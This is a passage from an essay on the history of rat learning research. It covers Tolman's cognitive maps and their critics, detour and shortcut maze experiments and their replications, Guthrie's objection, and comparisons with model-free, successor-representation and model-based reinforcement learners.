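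The pellets were an obvious reward, so this design doesn't raise the question of whether the training contained a hidden one. The law of effect predicts that both groups will press equally, since pressing had been rewarded equally in both. Illness by itself can't explain the difference either, because both groups had been ill. These rats also changed their behaviour without any new experience of what pressing led to, whereas Blodgett's rats had one rewarded run before they improved.

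The rats might still have come to dislike the lever itself, because they had often seen it shortly before the pellets. They would then avoid it without knowing what pressing does. An experimenter could check this with a single lever that delivers one food when the rat pushes it left and another when it pushes right. If the rat stops pushing in the direction that delivered the spoiled food but keeps pushing in the other, dislike of the lever can't be the reason.

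Long training with one lever and one food removes the effect, as Daw and his colleagues note. A rat that fails the test after months of practice might therefore have passed it in the first week. It may still know what the lever delivers, but this knowledge no longer controls whether it presses.

### A changed goal

These experiments suggest the first half of a criterion that one can reconstruct from Tolman: when an agent learns that its goal has changed, its next choice changes too, without new rewarded practice. The other half concerns changes to the routes, which experimenters usually test by blocking a path.

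This half fits what Tolman thought animals learn. In the sketch that Ritchie reprints, he describes what they learn as an expectation that behaving in a certain way towards something in their surroundings will lead to a certain goal. A rat with only a trained response has no such expectation, so a change in what it wants can't make it turn the other way.

The experiments meet this standard to different degrees. Blodgett's rats and those of Tolman and Honzik come close, but they had one rewarded run before they improved, and Hull's concept of incentive can explain the improvement. Spence and Lippitt's rats passed on the first day but failed on the second. Tolman and Gleitman's rats give stronger evidence, as do moderately trained rats in devaluation experiments.

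These results do not show that the rats compared alternatives. A thirsty rat at the fork of the Y might recall water, and then recall that it is on the right. The rat would be using stored knowledge for a new purpose, which a trained response does not allow, but it would not have to consider going left. People do the same when they get thirsty and walk to the kitchen without considering other rooms.

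A rat that considered both arms would have made the same choice as one that didn't, so we can't tell from the first turn whether the rat considered them. This is especially hard to tell in the Y-maze, because on the day of the test only one arm led to anything the rat needed. A rat that was both hungry and thirsty would at least have had a reason to compare the arms.

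## Rats faced with blocked paths: detours and shortcuts

Hunger and thirst change what a rat wants, while a barrier changes only how it can reach the food, so barriers test a different part of what the rat knows. In a detour test, an experimenter blocks a known route, and the rat's first new choice shows what it knew about the alternatives. These may be routes it has already run or, in a harder version, shortcuts it has never run.

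### Three paths and one barrier

In 1930 Tolman and Honzik published a detour experiment under the title "'Insight' in Rats". The psychologist Wolfgang Köhler had popularized the word "insight" with his reports of chimpanzees that suddenly solved problems, such as how to rake in food with a stick.

The maze offered three paths from a junction to the food, each longer than the one before. The first two paths merged into a final stretch that the third path avoided. Dewsbury (2000) reports in *Comparative cognition in the 1930s* that the rats learned to take the shortest path and, when they found it blocked, the next shortest.

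A barrier on the stretch shared by the first and second paths blocks both, and Tolman and Honzik's rats behaved as if they knew this. According to Hull's (1934) summary in *The Concept of the Habit-Family Hierarchy and Maze Learning*, the rats were less inclined to enter either path after meeting the barrier. Tolman and Honzik thought they had "definitely proved" insight.

### What three kinds of learner would do

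Some invented numbers show why the barrier is a harder test than a change of hunger or thirst. Let the food be worth 1, and let each step on the way to it multiply its worth by 0.9, so that food nearby counts for more than food far away. If the three paths take 4, 6 and 10 steps, their values at the junction are

path 1: 0.9⁴ ≈ 0.66

path 2: 0.9⁶ ≈ 0.53

path 3: 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35

Paths 1 and 2 share their last two steps. One day the rat runs up path 1, meets a barrier on the shared steps, and comes back to the junction. Suppose this one failure cuts the value of path 1 to 0.

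A model-free learner has lowered only the first of its three values. It now compares 0, 0.53 and 0.35, takes path 2, and meets the same barrier again.

A second kind of learner uses a successor representation, which is a stored prediction of which states will follow from the present one under the learner's habitual behaviour. For each path it keeps a row of numbers, with one number for every place in the maze. The number is high if the rat usually gets to that place soon after entering the path, and 0 if it never gets there. In this maze the numbers for the food box are 0.66, 0.53 and 0.35. The learner keeps what each place is worth in a separate list, and combines the two when it chooses:

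value of a path = sum over all places of (stored number for the place × reward at the place)

Running into the barrier changes only the row for path 1. The row for path 2 still reflects earlier runs, in which path 2 always led to the food. The value of path 2 is still 0.53 × 1, so this learner also takes path 2, relying on an outdated prediction of where it leads.

A model-based learner stores which places connect directly to which. When it meets the barrier, it deletes one connection. At the junction, it follows each path through the remaining connections and finds that paths 1 and 2 stop at the barrier, while path 3 still reaches the food in 10 steps. The values of the three paths are 0, 0 and 0.35, so it takes path 3. Deleting one connection changes the values of both path 1 and path 2 because the learner uses that connection to calculate both.

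The successor representation does much better when the reward changes. Suppose there is no barrier, path 3 passes a water dish after 5 steps, and the rat arrives thirsty and not at all hungry. The stored number for the dish is 0.9⁵ ≈ 0.59 on path 3 and 0 on the other two paths. Because the rat is thirsty and full, water has a value of 1 and food has a value of 0. The same sum now gives 0, 0 and 0.59 for paths 1, 2 and 3, so the learner takes path 3 at once, without having been rewarded for it. The rows did not need to change, because the paths still lead to the same places. The model-free learner keeps its old values and continues to take path 1.

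| Learner | Values after the barrier (paths 1, 2, 3) | First choice | Values when thirsty, no barrier | First choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stored values | 0, 0.53, 0.35 | path 2 | 0.66, 0.53, 0.35 | path 1 |
| Successor representation | 0, 0.53, 0.35 | path 2 | 0, 0, 0.59 | path 3 |
| Model with the blocked step removed | 0, 0, 0.35 | path 3 | 0, 0, 0.59 | path 3 |

A rat using a successor representation can therefore pass the tests with thirst or spoiled food, so those tests don't distinguish it from a rat that works out consequences step by step. The barrier on the shared stretch does distinguish them, unless the successor learner rehearses a run along path 2 that ends at the barrier and so corrects the row for path 2 before choosing. But to rehearse that run it would need to know which places connect to which, so it too would be using a model.

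### Hull's explanation without insight

Hull accepted Tolman and Honzik's result but explained it without crediting the rats with insight. He called the routes from one start to one goal a habit family. On each route, the rat makes a slight early version of its response to the goal. The rat can feel this anticipatory reaction, and the first movements of all the routes become connected to it. The effect of what happens on one route can therefore spread to the others, even if the same thing has never happened on them.

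Hull also supposed that when something prevents an animal from making an accustomed response, an inhibition builds up, much as a dog stops salivating to a bell that no longer brings food. In the three-path maze, the shared stretch is a minor goal, and paths 1 and 2 are the family of routes that lead to it. The barrier inhibits path 1, and the inhibition spreads to path 2. Path 3 is not in this smaller family, so it keeps its strength. If the inhibition takes 0.5 off each of the first two tendencies, they fall from 0.66 and 0.53 to 0.16 and 0.03, and path 3's 0.35 is now the strongest. On this account, the rat makes the same choice as the model-based learner without predicting anything.

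Like Hull's later idea of incentive, the explanation assumes that the rat has some of what Tolman claimed it had. Inhibition can spread to path 2 but not to path 3 only if something in the rat links path 2 to the shared stretch when the rat is at the junction. That link is stored information about where the path goes. Hull avoids the further claim that the rat uses this information to work out what would happen.

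Hull's brief explanation does not obviously cover the case where the barrier stands on path 1 before it joins path 2. Path 2 is then the best route left, and Tolman and Honzik's rats did take the next shortest path when they found the shortest one blocked. But this barrier also keeps the rat from reaching the shared stretch by path 1, so the inhibition should apparently spread to path 2 again and send the rat the long way round. To explain both cases, Hull would have to say why the inhibition spreads from one barrier and not from the other. An explanation based on an inner model needs no extra assumption, because the two barriers remove different connections from the model.

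Other psychologists doubted that insight was needed to explain the experiments. Dewsbury lists studies by Gilhousen in 1931, by Keller and Hill in 1936 and by Kuo in 1937. Kuo, a student of Tolman's, called words such as "insight" and "reasoning" "lazy substitutes for a more careful laboratory analysis".

Norman Maier met the same reaction. He let rats explore three tables connected by an elevated pathway, fed them on one table, and then put them down on another. The rats found their way to the table with the food, and Maier concluded that they had reasoned, because they had combined two experiences they had had separately. Wolfe and Spragg repeated his experiments in 1934 and attributed the solutions to ordinary learning. According to Dewsbury, both sides were arguing about whether known principles of learning could explain the results.

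### Strip-maps and comprehensive maps

Dolan and Dayan recount that stimulus-response psychologists compared the rat's nervous system to a telephone switchboard that connects incoming signals to outgoing movements. Tolman compared it instead to a map room, where incoming signals contribute to a map that determines the movements.

In 1948 Tolman added that such maps can be narrow or broad. A strip-map connects the animal's present position to the goal by a single path. A comprehensive map covers a wider area, so the animal can still find its way if it starts from somewhere else or its usual route changes. Either kind can be correct, and both lead to the same behaviour on an unchanged route. He thought maps become narrow because of brain damage, too few cues in the surroundings, too much practice on one path, or very strong motivation or frustration.

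A rat could have a separate strip-map for each path in the three-path maze and still fail the test. The strips wouldn't show that two of the paths share a final stretch, so after meeting the barrier the rat would take path 2. To choose path 3, it needs a map broad enough to show where the paths join. Like a diagram of an underground railway, this map has to show how the paths connect and roughly how long each route takes, but it need not show directions or distances across open ground.

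Some rats seemed to know more than this. In the 1920s Karl Lashley saw rats climb out of the alleys of his maze and run straight towards the food box. To do this on purpose, a rat must know the direction of the food from a place where it has always taken another route.

### The sunburst maze

Tolman, Ritchie and Kalish (1946) tested for this kind of knowledge in *Studies in Spatial Learning. I. Orientation and the Short-Cut*. They first admitted a weakness in Tolman's earlier theory. Tolman had in effect defined "this rat expects food at place L" to mean that a hungry rat, trained on a path to L, will run down that path. A stimulus-response theorist could accept this definition and just replace "expectation" with "response tendency".

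So they proposed a new definition of what it means for a rat to expect food at a place L. A hungry rat that has learned a path to L is put on that path, the path is blocked, and the rat is offered other paths, one of which points straight at L. The rat expects food at L if and only if it runs down the path that points there. Their example was a person who reads that there is bread in the kitchen. Someone who knew the kitchen only as the end of familiar routes would be helpless when all those routes were closed.

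The rats learned a roundabout route to food. They started on a short path, crossed a round table three feet wide, and went on through an alley with high walls. From the end of the alley they turned left, then right, then right again, and ran down a five-foot path to the food. The only light in the room came from a weak desk lamp, six inches behind the food box, that shone down this last path. Training took four days, and each rat made the complete run only five times.

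On the fifth day the experimenters closed the end of the alley and replaced the rest of the route with 18 straight paths, which radiated from the table at 10-degree intervals. Twelve were six feet long, but the six on the left were only two feet long because the room was too small. Each rat ran into the alley, found it closed, and came back to the table. It then went round the edge, tried several paths for a foot or so, and finally ran to the end of one.

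Three of the 56 rats made no choice within six minutes. Of the other 53, 19 (36 per cent) chose path 6, which ended four inches from where the entrance to the food box had been. An even spread over the twelve long paths would have put four or five rats on each. The next most popular was path 1, at the far right of the row, with 9 rats (17 per cent). Only 9 per cent chose either of the two paths closest to the trained route, numbers 9 and 10.

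Tolman and colleagues suspected that path 1 was popular because it was the last in the row, so it collected rats that would have gone further to the right. Two years later, Tolman instead attributed its popularity to its direction, straight towards the side of the room where the food had been. Both explanations are possible, but under the second an awkward result becomes a partial success, and the test is easier to pass because choosing either of two paths counts as a sign of a map.

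No rat chose a path in less than 85 seconds, and the average was almost three and a half minutes. During that time the rats were trying out the paths by walking on them, and perhaps also by imagining them. A rat a foot along a path could see whether it led towards the lamp.

### Did the rats run towards the lamp?

The lamp is the obvious weakness of the experiment. It stood almost exactly where the food had been, and every rat had ended every run by going towards it. Tolman and colleagues raised this objection themselves and replied to it. In training, a rat on the last path had the lamp straight ahead. On path 6 the lamp was 50 degrees off to one side. If rats had taken path 6 because the light looked similar enough to how it had in training, they should have taken the neighbouring paths almost as often, since the lamp was 40 and 60 degrees off to the side on those. Only five rats took path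 5 or path 7. The researchers concluded that the rats used the lamp as a landmark to tell where they were and so where the food had been.

Kim (2022), in *A historical examination of the evidence for cognitive maps*, finds two problems with this reply. First, the lamp was straight ahead only on the last path, so rats crossing the table in training had also seen it from the side. Second, it is as hard to explain with a map as with the lamp why so few rats chose the paths next to path 6. All the paths looked alike, and the far ends of paths 5 and 7 were only about 16 inches from the end of path 6, so a rat with a fairly good idea of where the food had been should often have picked one of them. Either the rats could tell the direction of the food to within 10 degrees after five runs, or the peak at path 6 was partly due to chance.

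The new definition of "expects" does not help here, because it depends only on which path the rat takes. A rat that just runs towards lamps would also satisfy it. A behavioural definition can pick out rats with a map only if the experimenter has arranged the room so that no other rat would take the same path.

B. F. Ritchie tried a variation with 50 rats, training 25 to find food at the left end of a T-shaped maze and 25 to find it at the right end. He then turned the table and starting path around, so that the rats entered from the opposite side of the room, and gave them a closed alley and radiating paths as before. Of the 50 rats, 42 chose a path. They tended to go to the correct side of the room, though not towards the exact place where the food had been. A trained left or right turn would have taken them to the wrong side, so they had learned something about the room. But there were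 lamps in this room too, and the rats may have learned only which side the food was on.

### Attempts to repeat the result

The sunburst result has not held up. Kim reviews the attempts to repeat it, which textbooks rarely mention.

Gentry, Brown and Kaplan used the same maze and procedure in 1947, except that all 18 paths were equally long. No rat took path 6, while 37.5 per cent took path 9 or 10, next to the route they knew. Using a stronger lamp or moving the lamp to the other side for the test made no difference. In 1958 Birch and Korn went back to the short paths on the left, in case the longer ones had affected the result. Only 7 of their 12 rats made a final choice, and none of them chose path 5, 6 or 7. When Birch and Korn counted every time a rat put its whole body into a path, more than half of the entries were into the four paths nearest the closed alley.

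Tolman and colleagues had thought that the rats that missed path 6 needed only a few more days of training. Gentry's team tested this by adding nine training runs and again saw no rat take path 6, while 30 per cent took path 9 or 10. Birch and Korn added 20 runs, and their rats did not take the shortcut more often either, though the lamp now had more influence on which way they went. Tolman's later remark that too much practice narrows a map could explain these results. But then any benefit from extra training would count as evidence for maps, while any harm would not count against them, unless someone says beforehand how much training is too much.

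Such a simple route also had no wrong turns to count, so it was hard to know how well the rats had learned it. Gentry, Brown and Lee therefore trained 80 rats in a maze with eight choice points for 11 days, until they averaged only 0.35 errors per run. They then closed the route and offered ten new paths. Only 5 per cent of the rats took the one that led to the food. More than half took one of the two paths next to the closed one, which pointed away from the food. So although the rats knew the maze well, they had not learned a direction to the food that they could use.

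In 1967 Young and colleagues kept rats from seeing the room by enclosing the maze, lighting it from inside, and carrying the rats to it in an opaque box. The rats favoured the right-hand paths, where the food had been, which seemed to support Tolman. But the training route had one left turn and two right turns, and the preference disappeared when the researchers added a second left turn. The result shows that an uneven number of turns can produce what looks like a sense of direction. It does not show that rats in an open room lack a map, because rats that cannot see out have little to build one from.

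The most recent repetition in Kim's review, by Wilson and Wilson (2018), tested people in a virtual-reality version of the maze, with 20 in each condition. With a light at the goal, four people took path 6, more than took any other path. With even lighting and no mark at the goal, one person took path 6 and seven took path 9 or 10. FORRT's online atlas of replications, in its entry for *Studies in spatial learning. I. Orientation and the short-cut*, lists this study as the only replication attempt and as a failure, but leaves out the earlier work with rats.

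The difference between four people and one is small. But people can learn the layout of a place well enough to take a new shortcut, and almost none did so in the second condition. The sunburst maze may therefore be a poor test, which even an animal that is good at forming maps would probably fail after so little experience. Failure in this maze is weak evidence that rats have no maps, and the 19 rats that took path 6 are no longer enough to show that they do.

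Nobody has explained why those 19 rats went where they did. Chance alone is very unlikely to produce so many. Running straight at the light is not a good explanation either, because path 5 ended nearest the lamp and only about two rats took it. Gentry's rats had a lamp in the same place and ignored the shortcut. Kim knows of no paper in which Tolman mentions the 1947 repetition or Birch and Korn's. The later papers in Tolman's series on spatial learning mainly used a cross-shaped maze instead.

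### Simpler explanations of a shortcut

According to Kim, Andrew Bennett argued in 1996 that no study had ruled out every explanation simpler than a cognitive map, and that researchers should stop using the term. In the same year, Simon Benhamou argued that the evidence from rats did not support the assumption that mammals form such maps.

A beacon at the goal and trained turns are two simpler explanations. A third is path integration, in which an animal keeps a running record of how far it has gone and in which direction. A rat that did this on the way to the food would store the straight line from the start to the food box, and could later follow it without knowing anything else about the room. In the sunburst maze, that line would lead down path 6.

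Hull's theory also predicts shortcuts. He assumed that rats running about freely in early life acquire families of habits for getting from one place to another in open space. When one long route then leads to food, the shorter routes in the same family become active without practice. Hull used this to explain why rats in mazes are drawn into blind alleys that point towards the food. Unlike Tolman's account, his also predicts that animals that have had no normal chance to move about freely should show little or no such transfer.

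More recent evidence comes from bats. In 2020 Harten and colleagues reported that bats flew straight home along routes they appeared never to have used. Kim counts this in favour of maps, but adds that the bats may have steered by a landmark the researchers did not know about. That possibility is very hard to exclude outdoors. A single field study may not be able to rule out every simpler explanation, although several studies can each rule out one.

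### A changed route

The second half of the criterion reconstructed from Tolman requires the agent to switch to the correct path at the first opportunity after a route changes. A second attempt does not count, because by then a model-free learner has also found out that path 2 is closed.

The test needs at least two controls. First, there must be no visible beacon at the goal, or any other cue that the agent can simply approach. Second, the agent must not have practised the new route. For a shortcut, this means that it has never travelled the path and that its training has not favoured turns in that direction. For a detour, the requirement is weaker, because a rat can know where the third path leads only by having been there. The rat must not have been rewarded for taking that path after meeting a barrier on the shared stretch.

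A rat that has just failed on path 1 has only two paths left and will pick the right one half the time by guessing. It might also follow a crude rule, such as taking the path least like the one that failed. An experimenter can check for both by moving the barrier. Path 2 is the right choice if the barrier is before the point where paths 1 and 2 join, but a barrier after that point blocks both, so the rat should take path 3. If a group of rats chooses correctly in both situations on the first attempt, it is neither guessing nor following a fixed rule.

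By this standard, the three-path experiment is better evidence than the more famous sunburst maze. It also comes closer to inner trial than the experiments with thirst and spoiled food, because a rat that rejects path 2 without running it has used a prediction about an action to decide whether to perform it. But a rat might choose path 3 without considering path 2, by starting from its memory of the food and mentally tracing the open connections back along path 3 to the junction.

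## Guthrie's objection: a map does not move the rat

A rat that comes back from the barrier may know that only the third path still leads to the food, but Edwin Guthrie, a stimulus-response psychologist at the University of Washington, objected that Tolman's theory did not explain how such knowledge makes the rat move. In *The Psychology of Learning*, a textbook he published in 1935 and revised in 1952, Guthrie argued that signs in Tolman's theory make a rat realise, judge or suppose something, but do not make it act. "So far as the theory is concerned the rat is left buried in thought," he wrote, adding that if the rat gets to the food box, that is its own concern.

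Miller, Galanter and Pribram (1960) sided with Tolman against the stimulus-response psychologists. But in *Images and Plans*, the opening chapter of their book on planning, they quoted Guthrie's objection and added that, as far as they knew, nobody had answered it adequately.

### The gap between knowing and doing

Guthrie's complaint can be set out as an argument:

1. What a rat learns about a maze is what leads to what, for example that the left arm leads to food.
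2. This knowledge is compatible with any movement. A hungry rat that has it may go left, a full rat may stay where it is, and a rat that has since become ill from that food may go right.
3. So the knowledge does not entail a movement. To predict one, a theory needs a rule that links what the rat knows and what it wants to what it does.

Hunger gives the rat a goal, but the theory still needs a rule for getting from the goal and the map to an action. Miller and his co-authors suspect that cognitive theorists left the rule out because it seemed too obvious to state: a hungry rat that knows where the food is will go there and eat. But this rule has exceptions, since after long training rats keep pressing a lever for food they no longer want. It also doesn't specify what a rat will do when it knows two routes to the food, or wants both food and water.

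Miller and colleagues point out that Tolman himself assumes that rats act on what they know when he infers a rat's knowledge from its behavior. For example, he sees the rat go left and concludes that it knows the food is there. Because the inference depends on this assumption, it can't also explain why rats act on what they know.

They make the same complaint about Köhler, who thought that an animal that had grasped the whole layout of a problem would behave appropriately. Karl Lashley once told Köhler about a new steel bridge in Alaska, at the end of a road blasted along nine miles of cliffs. Lashley had walked across the bridge and found only forest and a few bear trails on the other side.

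### Rats that pull a string

Guthrie made a fuller case in 1937, in *Tolman on Associative Learning*. Tolman had described rats that learned to pull in a pan of food by a string, and had argued that they pulled because they expected the string to bring the food. Guthrie looked at how the rats had been trained. The experimenter let a hungry rat eat from the pan, then slowly drew the pan away, and the rat clutched at it and pulled it back. Later the experimenter drew the pan out of reach, and the rat, scrabbling after it, sometimes caught the string and pulled. The experimenter gradually increased the distance until rats pulled the pan in from 50 centimetres.

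Guthrie thought the training had enticed the rat to pull while it was hungry and looking at the string, and that it later pulled in the same circumstances without being enticed. In his account, food did not have to strengthen anything. Eating its fill ended the rat's hunger, so it had no chance to learn another response to the string while hungry. It would therefore pull again when its hunger returned, perhaps weeks later.

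Tolman needed another principle to explain how the expectation leads to pulling the string. By 1937 he had supplied one, which Guthrie quotes. According to this principle, an animal with such an expectation and the right motivation tends to treat the nearer object in whatever way will get it to the more distant object, or away from it. This is the kind of rule needed to answer Guthrie's objection, but it is vague. If a rat can pull either a short string with a little food or a long one with more, the principle doesn't determine which it will pull.

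Guthrie accepted that things become signs of what is to come, and he did not deny that rats have expectations. His main objection was that his own account predicted the rat's movement without appealing to expectations. But because his account starts from movements, it works best for those the rat has already made in that situation. It has no equally direct explanation for why a rat's first choice after meeting a barrier is correct.

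Guthrie also remarked that Tolman's kinds of learning seemed to apply only to "very nice and very wise people". He had noticed himself reacting to signals in highly inappropriate ways, as someone might get up to answer a doorbell that rang on the radio. If animals always did what they expected would get them what they wanted, they would make mistakes only when their expectations were false.

### Tolman's reply

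Tolman replied in 1938 with a two-page note, *A Reply to Professor Guthrie*, in which he agreed with Guthrie "to a surprising extent". He accepted that animals learn many stupid things, and placed learning on a scale from "dumb" conditioning to wise expectation. He thought that if psychology had to have a single principle, it would be easier to treat conditioning as a simple kind of expectation than the other way round. He also doubted that Guthrie could explain latent learning.

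Tolman disagreed about when the rats acquired the expectation. From watching them, he felt that they acquired it just before they first pulled the string in, and that they pulled because of it. He admitted that this was "pretty awful anthropomorphism", and added that an expectation in his sense needs neither words nor consciousness.

This is the right kind of claim to make against Guthrie, because it gives the expectation a causal role in the movement. But Tolman offers only his impression as evidence, and he adds nothing to the principle that Guthrie had quoted. He went further towards a system in another 1938 paper, on what determines behaviour at a choice point. According to *Edward Tolman*, a teaching page from the University of Texas at El Paso, he paired each condition that an experimenter can control with a variable inside the animal, such as the time since the last meal with a demand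 for food.

### Expectancies as postulates

Kenneth MacCorquodale and Paul Meehl, who had run their own latent-learning experiments, tried to supply exact rules in a long 1954 chapter on Tolman. They granted that his experiments embarrassed stimulus-response theorists, but thought he used metaphors such as maps "to bridge over some very serious axiomatic gaps". They therefore rewrote his theory as a list of postulates.

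The basic unit is an expectancy, which has three parts: a situation, a response and an outcome. A rat in Spence and Lippitt's Y-shaped maze might have the expectancy that, at the fork, turning right leads to water. An expectancy becomes stronger as the rat goes through the sequence more often. Two further postulates, here in simplified form, connect it to movement:

valence of an outcome = present need × learned value of the outcome for that need

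tendency to respond = strength of the expectancy × valence of the outcome

Apart from random fluctuations, the rat makes the response with the strongest tendency. Suppose the rat has learned both arms equally well, so that each expectancy has a strength of 0.8, and that food and water both have a learned value of 1. When the rat is thirsty but not hungry, its need for water is 1 and its need for food is 0. The tendency to turn right is 0.8 × 1 × 1 = 0.8 and the tendency to turn left is 0.8 × 0 × 1 = 0, so the rat turns right.

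These equations look much like Hull's, but each expectancy includes a particular outcome, so thirst can strengthen the tendency to turn towards water without affecting the tendency to turn the other way.

Another postulate lets expectancies combine. If a rat expects a left turn to lead to a certain box, and then meets something new in that box, it comes to expect the new thing after a left turn. This accounts for the behavior of Tolman and Gleitman's rats, which avoided the turn that led to a box where they had been shocked. If the shock has a valence of −1 and the new expectancy has a strength of 0.8, the tendency to make that turn is −0.8.

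With these postulates the theory predicts a movement, which meets Guthrie's objection as he stated it. The remaining difficulty is finding values for quantities such as the rat's need for water. An experimenter who estimated that need from how often the rat turned right could not then use it to explain the turn. The estimate has to come from something else, such as how long the rat has gone without drinking.

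### Model, valuation and choice rule

In current theories of reinforcement learning, a model predicts where each action leads, a separate valuation gives the predicted outcome a number, and a choice rule uses the numbers to select an action. *Cognitive maps and schizophrenia* (2024) accordingly attributes behaviour to an agent's representation of its task together with its learning and decision-making algorithms.

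The choice rule matters more than it may seem to. In the three-path maze, a rat that has removed the blocked step from its model gives the paths the values 0, 0 and 0.35. A common choice rule, the softmax, converts such values into probabilities:

probability of a path = e^(β × value of that path) / sum of e^(β × value) over all the paths

The number β sets how closely a rat's choice follows the values. A rat with β at 10 takes path 3 about 94 per cent of the time, and one with β at 2 takes it half the time. A rat with β at 0 picks each path equally often, as if it knew nothing, although it has the same correct map as the other two and wants the food just as much.

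Guthrie was right that a map does not determine a movement, even together with a goal. Once a theory includes a choice rule, researchers can test it against what animals do. *Predictive representations* (2024) describes a study in which rats and people had to find their way through new maze layouts. The researchers calculated how likely those routes would have been for a model-free agent, a model-based agent and an agent with a successor representation. Both species behaved most like the agent with a successor representation and least like the model-free one.

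This calculation required choice rules as well as the three maps. The agent that best matched the rats did not work out consequences step by step, so good navigation in a changing maze is not enough to show that an animal does.

Two parts of Guthrie's gap remain. The first is how the rat decides when to stop deliberating. In a maze with 14 junctions and two options at each, there are 2¹⁴ = 16,384 combinations of turns. A rat that imagined every one, at a tenth of a second each, would stand at the start for 27 minutes. Tolman observed that real rats do hesitate at junctions, but then they go. A planner can stop sooner by searching more cleverly or by weighing the benefit of further thought against the time it takes, but working out that benefit also takes thought. Programmers often just limit how far ahead the agent looks. The agent then acts, but the programmer has decided when it stops deliberating.

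The second is why the agent has this goal and not another. A hungry and thirsty rat with food four steps to the left and water four steps to the right will tend to go left if food is worth more to it. The model and the choice rule do not explain why food is worth more, because valuation starts from the worth of each outcome. Physiology can explain much of this for hunger and thirst, but it is less clear what would explain why a rat that needs nothing explores an empty maze.

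### Did Tolman mean a map in the head?

Guthrie assumed in his objection that Tolman was describing something inside the rat, and most later writers read Tolman the same way. *Place vs. Response Learning* (Goodman, 2021) gives the usual account, in which rats acquire maps of their surroundings and use them to infer how to reach the food.

The philosopher Tyler Delmore thinks this is a misreading. In *Re-Charting Tolman's Cognitive Maps* (2025), he argues that the maps were a behaviourist's instrument, which psychologists could use to picture the causes of behaviour, and that Tolman was not claiming that the animal has a representation in its head. On this view, Tolman was continuing an old quarrel among behaviourists about whether psychology should be modelled on the physiology of reflexes. As early as 1922, Tolman had called for "a behaviorism which shall be not a mere physiology".

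Part of Delmore's evidence comes from Tolman's 1948 article on cognitive maps. The article began as a popular lecture at Berkeley, and its descriptions of the map are full of qualifications, such as "cognitive-like map". It ends with a discussion of war, racial prejudice and how to bring up children. Tolman blames things like hatred of outsiders on maps that are too narrow, which can hardly be records of where things are.

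A diagram Tolman published in 1949 supports this. It shows a person as a circle labelled "Cognitive Map", with regions for goals such as sexual activity and social approval. In the diagram, punishment blocks the way to the first goal, and the resulting frustration turns into aggression against another group. A psychologist drew this map to show what causes the aggression, not to depict anything the person has stored.

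Delmore also points out that Tolman hardly mentioned cognitive maps in the rest of his career. In 1959 Tolman described his theoretical concepts as "merely an aid to thinking" and as a tentative logic for predicting behaviour. Finally, Delmore argues that the experiments do not require internal maps, citing the lamp in the sunburst maze as his example. A recent meta-analysis, *Tolman's Sunburst Maze 80 Years on*, confirms that the sunburst result is weak evidence, but the lamp does not explain the three-path detour.

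Delmore himself quotes the sentence that is hardest for his argument, in which Tolman wrote in 1948 that "something like a field map of the environment gets established in the rat's brain". Delmore replies that "field map" was a term from Gestalt psychology for a diagram of the forces acting on a person. The term may have come from there, but Tolman was describing something in the rat's brain rather than a psychologist's diagram.

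Matsui and Yanagawa (2026), in *Ambivalent Tolman*, largely agree with Delmore but find Tolman's writing more ambiguous. They quote a passage from the 1920s in which he defines adjusting to an act as achieving a representation of its expected results. In another, he suggests that a superior animal may represent the results of still further behaviour, and so on through a whole chain. This comes close to describing inner trial, about twenty years before the article on maps.

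Matsui and Yanagawa also report that Tolman later accepted "hypothetical constructs". MacCorquodale and Meehl introduced this term in 1948 for concepts that do more than summarize how behaviour depends on circumstances. They contrasted these with "intervening variables", which are only such summaries. Tolman's acceptance of hypothetical constructs is hard to reconcile with his 1959 remark. Delmore seems right that Tolman often treated his concepts as tools for prediction, but the evidence does not show that he never meant more than that.

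In *The Hippocampus as a Cognitive Map* (1978), John O'Keefe and Lynn Nadel claimed that maps exist in the brain. Delmore notes that they distinguished their maps from Tolman's, which they thought were good metaphors but did not seem to be meant as "existing within the brain, as we propose here". Their claim depends on evidence about the hippocampus, such as place cells, and could be true even if Tolman never held it.

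If Delmore is right, Guthrie's objection is more damaging to Tolman. Discovering a real map in a rat would teach us something about the rat, even if we did not know how the map affects its movements. But a map that is only a tool for predicting behaviour is useless if it does not predict what the rat will do.

### The link from model to choice

An agent may have a map that does not control its choices. A version of the plus-shaped maze that Goodman describes can reveal this. A rat always starts from the north arm and finds food in the west arm, which means turning right at the centre. It can reach the food either by learning where the food is or by learning to turn right. The experimenter then starts it from the south arm. A rat that goes by place now turns left into the west arm, while a rat that goes by trained response turns right again, into the east arm.

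In 1996 Mark Packard and James McGaugh ran this test while temporarily inactivating parts of rats' brains. After a week of training, most of the untreated rats went to the place where the food had been. After another week, most of them repeated the turn they had made in training. But rats that had trained for the full two weeks went to the place when the researchers numbed their caudate nucleus, a part of the striatum. So these rats still knew where the food had been, although a habit had come to control the turn. An investigator who found the map in an untreated rat at that stage and concluded that it was guiding the choice would have been wrong.

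A criterion for inner trial must therefore require the model to influence the choice. As with Craik's criterion, an investigator can test for this influence by changing what the model predicts while keeping the agent's surroundings, needs and habits the same. Disabling the map is a weaker test, because a rat may choose badly after brain damage for many reasons. Researchers can change specific predictions more easily in an artificial network, where they can edit the internal activity directly.

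Behavioural tests examine the same link indirectly. In a detour test, the experimenter changes the rat's model by letting the rat run into a barrier. The method's weakness is that this experience may also change something else, such as the inhibition in Hull's explanation.

The map also has to affect which action the rat chooses. Suppose a rat's map makes it run faster as it nears the food, but the rat takes every turn out of habit. The map affects the rat's behaviour, but if an experimenter distorted it, the rat would speed up in the wrong places and still take the same path.

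## Rats that hesitate at a junction: vicarious trial and error

A rat at a junction sometimes stops and looks back and forth between the arms before running down one. At other times it runs straight through. In the 1930s Karl Muenzinger, a psychologist at the University of Colorado, named the hesitation vicarious trial and error. The name implies that the rat tries out the arms in thought instead of on foot. If it does, the hesitation may be when the rat's map affects its choice. Guthrie could not find this link between map and choice in Tolman's theory.

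For decades psychologists could only count the head movements. Neuroscientists can now record from a rat's brain while the rat hesitates, and they have found activity that represents places in arms it has not yet entered.

### What Tolman counted

Tolman studied the behaviour on a jumping stand that Karl Lashley had designed. The rat faces two doors that look different, for example one white and one black, and the experimenter swaps their positions at random. If the rat jumps at the correct door, the door falls open and the rat reaches food. The other door is locked, and a rat that jumps at it drops into a net. Tolman added a ledge in front of each door so a rat that chose wrongly could jump back and try again.

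Tolman found that rats looked back and forth more when the doors were easy to tell apart, contrary to what one would expect. They hesitated more between white and black than between white and grey, even though they learned to tell white from black sooner. The hesitation began when the rats started to learn, or just before, and declined once they had learned. When Geier and Levin gave different rats the same problem, the better learners hesitated more. In mazes, though, Jackson found that rats hesitated more at difficult junctions, and that the poorer learners hesitated most.

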